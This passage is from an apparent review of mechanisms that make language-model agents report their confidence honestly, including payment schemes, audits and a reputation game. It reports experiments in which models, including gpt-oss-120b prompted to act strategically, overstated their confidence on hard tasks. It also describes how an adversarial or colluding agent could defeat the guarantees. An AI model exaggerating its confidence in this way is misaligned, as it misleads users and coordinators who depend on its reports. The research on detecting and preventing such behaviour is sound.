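|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward only | 0.750 | 0.838 | +0.088 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.750 | 0.738 | −0.012 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.750 | 0.638 | −0.112 |

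Compensated scoring, which Zhou and colleagues credit to earlier work by Craig Boutilier, leaves out the third part. This scoring already makes honesty the best policy, since the agent's payoff depends only on its Brier reward. The third part adds a loss of 0.1, because the agent pays 0.6 for a place it expects to be worth only 0.5, and this makes the total loss from the lie about nine times as large.

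The Brier reward is still necessary. Without it, the agent in the example would do equally well with any report below 0.6, so the coordinator could infer from the report only that the agent shouldn't be selected. In one of the paper's simulated cases, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without reducing its reward.

Zhou and colleagues prove that under their assumptions honest reporting is the only report that maximizes an agent's expected payoff, whatever its peers report.

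### What agents did when they could see the payoffs

An agent can follow these incentives only if it can work out what they are, so Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool didn't mark the best one, and each model still chose its own report.

| Scheme | Average distance from belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection and order as honest reports | Chose a report with the highest payoff |
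|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Both schemes that cancel the benefit of selection nearly eliminated exaggeration. With only the Brier reward, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6% in the earlier test without the tool. Seeing the payoffs may have shown the agents how much they could gain by lying, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

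The simpler scheme did better on most measures. Its reports were closer to the agents' beliefs, and it reproduced the honest selection 7 percentage points more often. Perhaps its payoffs are easier to read, because they form a simple curve that peaks at the agent's belief.

Reports under audited pivot scoring had a slightly better Brier score (0.403 against 0.412), but this isn't evidence that they were more honest. The agents' actual beliefs scored 0.414, so the reports scored better by departing from those beliefs in a direction that happened to be right.

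The argument for audited pivot scoring, the more complex scheme, rests mainly on simulations. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to a program's payoff estimates, the reports changed the selection in 18.6% of cases with compensated scoring and 11.2% with audited pivot scoring. Compensated scoring did as well only when they made its Brier reward about eight times as large, which makes the payments much larger and more variable. In the test with real language models, however, the errors were not random, and compensated scoring matched the honest selection more often.

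These scores also show that honest reports can be of little use when the beliefs behind them are inaccurate. Always reporting 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, far better than the 0.414 of the agents' beliefs. Incentives can make an agent report what it believes, but they can't make the belief accurate, so a group still needs recalibration. However, when Zhou and colleagues first had the agents revise their beliefs together, the beliefs became more accurate on average but worse at identifying the best agents. The Brier score improved from 0.414 to 0.198, but a standard measure of how well the selected documents were ranked fell from 0.453 to 0.364.

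### What the payments depend on

The coordinator must know exactly how much each agent values being selected. Suppose that value is 1 and the coordinator underestimates it by 5%, leaving 0.05 of the benefit uncancelled. Under compensated scoring with $\eta = 1$, any agent within 0.22 of the cutoff can then gain by lying. With the pivot charge and a single place worth 1, that range is only about 0.05. The paper's simulations measured how often the selection matched the one honest reports would produce. A 5% error reduced that share from 100% of queries to 46.5% for audited pivot scoring and to about 15% for compensated scoring.

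The theorem also assumes that agents respond to average payments. In the example, suppose the rival honestly reports 0.6, wins the place and pays a charge of 0.5. If the coordinator checks 30% of answers, the rival loses 0.5 in the 70% of rounds without a check. It earns about 5.6 when a check finds its answer right and 1.6 when a check finds it wrong. Its average is 0.86, but an agent that dislikes risk, or learns from only a few rounds, may not behave as the theorem predicts. Checking fewer answers makes the payments more variable. On the web queries, their variance was 15 times as high with a 10% chance of a check as with full checking, and the coordinator checked no one in about half of the rounds.

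A deployed language model may not respond to such payments. In the experiments, the payoffs were numbers in a prompt. Agents that weren't told about a reward didn't cross the cutoff, so a group may be better off not rewarding selection. The payments make more sense if training or competition between providers has already given agents a reason to try to be selected.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that agents have no outside motive. An adversarial agent that wants the group to answer wrongly benefits from being selected, and the coordinator can't cancel that benefit because it can't observe it. Suppose the agent knows its answer is wrong and claims 1.0 against a rival at 0.6. Compared with an honest report of 0, it loses 1 from the Brier reward and 0.6 from the charge. If a wrong group answer is worth more than 1.6 to the agent, it still gains by lying, and if it doesn't care about the payments,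 no charge will stop it. Its repeated losses could help the coordinator identify it, but the coordinator would then be relying on a track record.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that collude or write their answers strategically. It assumes each answer is fixed before the agent states its confidence, but an agent in a debate can change its argument as well as its confidence.

### When only future trust limits exaggeration

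Most groups don't pay their agents, so an agent that exaggerates risks only its reputation. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse this case with one agent and one listener over two rounds. The listener is a human user rather than a peer agent, and they model the user as a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

In each round, the agent privately learns whether a task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence. In the tested version, the agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. The user can delegate the task for a fee of 0.10 or do it without the agent at a cost of 0.50. A completed task is worth 1, so the user should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

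The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it gets easy tasks. A strategic agent acts only to earn fees. The user learns from a task's outcome only after delegating the task. The coordinator in Armstrong's test of MARGIN was limited in the same way when it checked only the agent it had chosen.

Arghal and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy. Strategic agents never report honestly in an equilibrium where their reports influence the user. If the user trusted every report, they would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail. The agent would then lose no trust by making a false report, so it would start to lie.

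How often it lies about hard tasks depends on its reputation. If its reputation would survive a failure, it always claims high confidence. If a single failure would end the user's trust, it has to weigh the two fees. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent gives to the first fee and $1-\delta$ the weight it gives to the second. By lying, it earns the first fee and keeps the second only if it succeeds, which happens 15% of the time. By admitting low confidence, it gives up the first fee and keeps the second. Lying is better if

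$$\delta + 0.15\,(1-\delta) > 1-\delta$$

which means $\delta > 0.46$. A more patient agent lies only some of the time, but it doesn't stop, because if it never lied, failures would again look like bad luck.

A strategic agent may also understate its confidence on easy tasks. In equilibrium, this happens only if the agent also overstates its confidence on some hard tasks and the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

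Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role. They told the model its true chance of success, so an exaggerated report couldn't be an honest mistake. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of $\delta$, it reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Where theory predicts that it should always lie about hard tasks, it lied 72% of the time. One reason was that it predicted the user would accept a high-confidence report only about 68% of the time in cases where the user always would.

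The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and that it should maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore measures how far the model exaggerates when it has a reason and permission to do so, not how often it would exaggerate unprompted. The rate also depended on the wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt.

The model also exaggerated when it had to estimate its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions once normally and once as a player in the game:

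| | Asked normally | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence gap between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points, but most of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain. Exaggeration shows more clearly on the questions where the model normally stated less than 60% confidence. In the game, it claimed at least 60% on 65% of them.

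A user who knows how often agents lie can discount their reports but still can't tell which are false. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and every agent is strategic, reporting at the measured rates. A high report then means a 59.6% chance of success, just below the 60% that makes delegation worthwhile. The informed user would delegate nothing, although half the tasks were worth delegating. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, averaged over their test cases, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the possible gains from delegation. Knowing how the agent reports would recover only 29% of that loss.

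### Whether people penalize confident mistakes

The user in this game updates beliefs perfectly, which real listeners don't. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that people do penalize a confident witness who turns out to be wrong. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript and found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one, but less credible if the transcript revealed an error in the testimony.

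In the second experiment in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They first trusted the confident witness more, but trusted the unsure one more after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match.

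That evidence was free and easy to understand. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when it isn't. In their second study, 377 people guessed the weights of five people from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser, and could win a prize for accuracy. The adviser was either always right or always wrong, and stated a confidence of either about 95% or about 30%. After each photograph, some participants learned how accurate the advice had been, some didn't, and some could find out by paying one lottery ticket, half of the most they could earn on a photograph.

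When feedback was free, participants gave confident advisers who were wrong a credibility rating of 2.39 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for unsure advisers who were equally wrong. But the lower rating didn't clearly affect how much participants followed the advice. The next table shows how far they moved their guesses towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
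|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a cost | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, wrong advisers had less influence than right ones, but the difference in influence between confident and unsure wrong advisers could be due to chance. Without free feedback, confidence increased an adviser's influence whether or not the advice was right.

Participants who had to pay for feedback also checked confident advisers less, buying feedback 0.63 times on average with a confident adviser and 1.58 times with an unsure one. Confidence therefore made advice more persuasive and mistakes less likely to be discovered. These experiments can't show whether language models check their peers in the same way. If they do, an agent that exaggerates its confidence would gain influence and face fewer checks. Under audited pivot scoring, exaggerating doesn't reduce checks, because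 the coordinator sets the chance of a check before it sees any agent's confidence.
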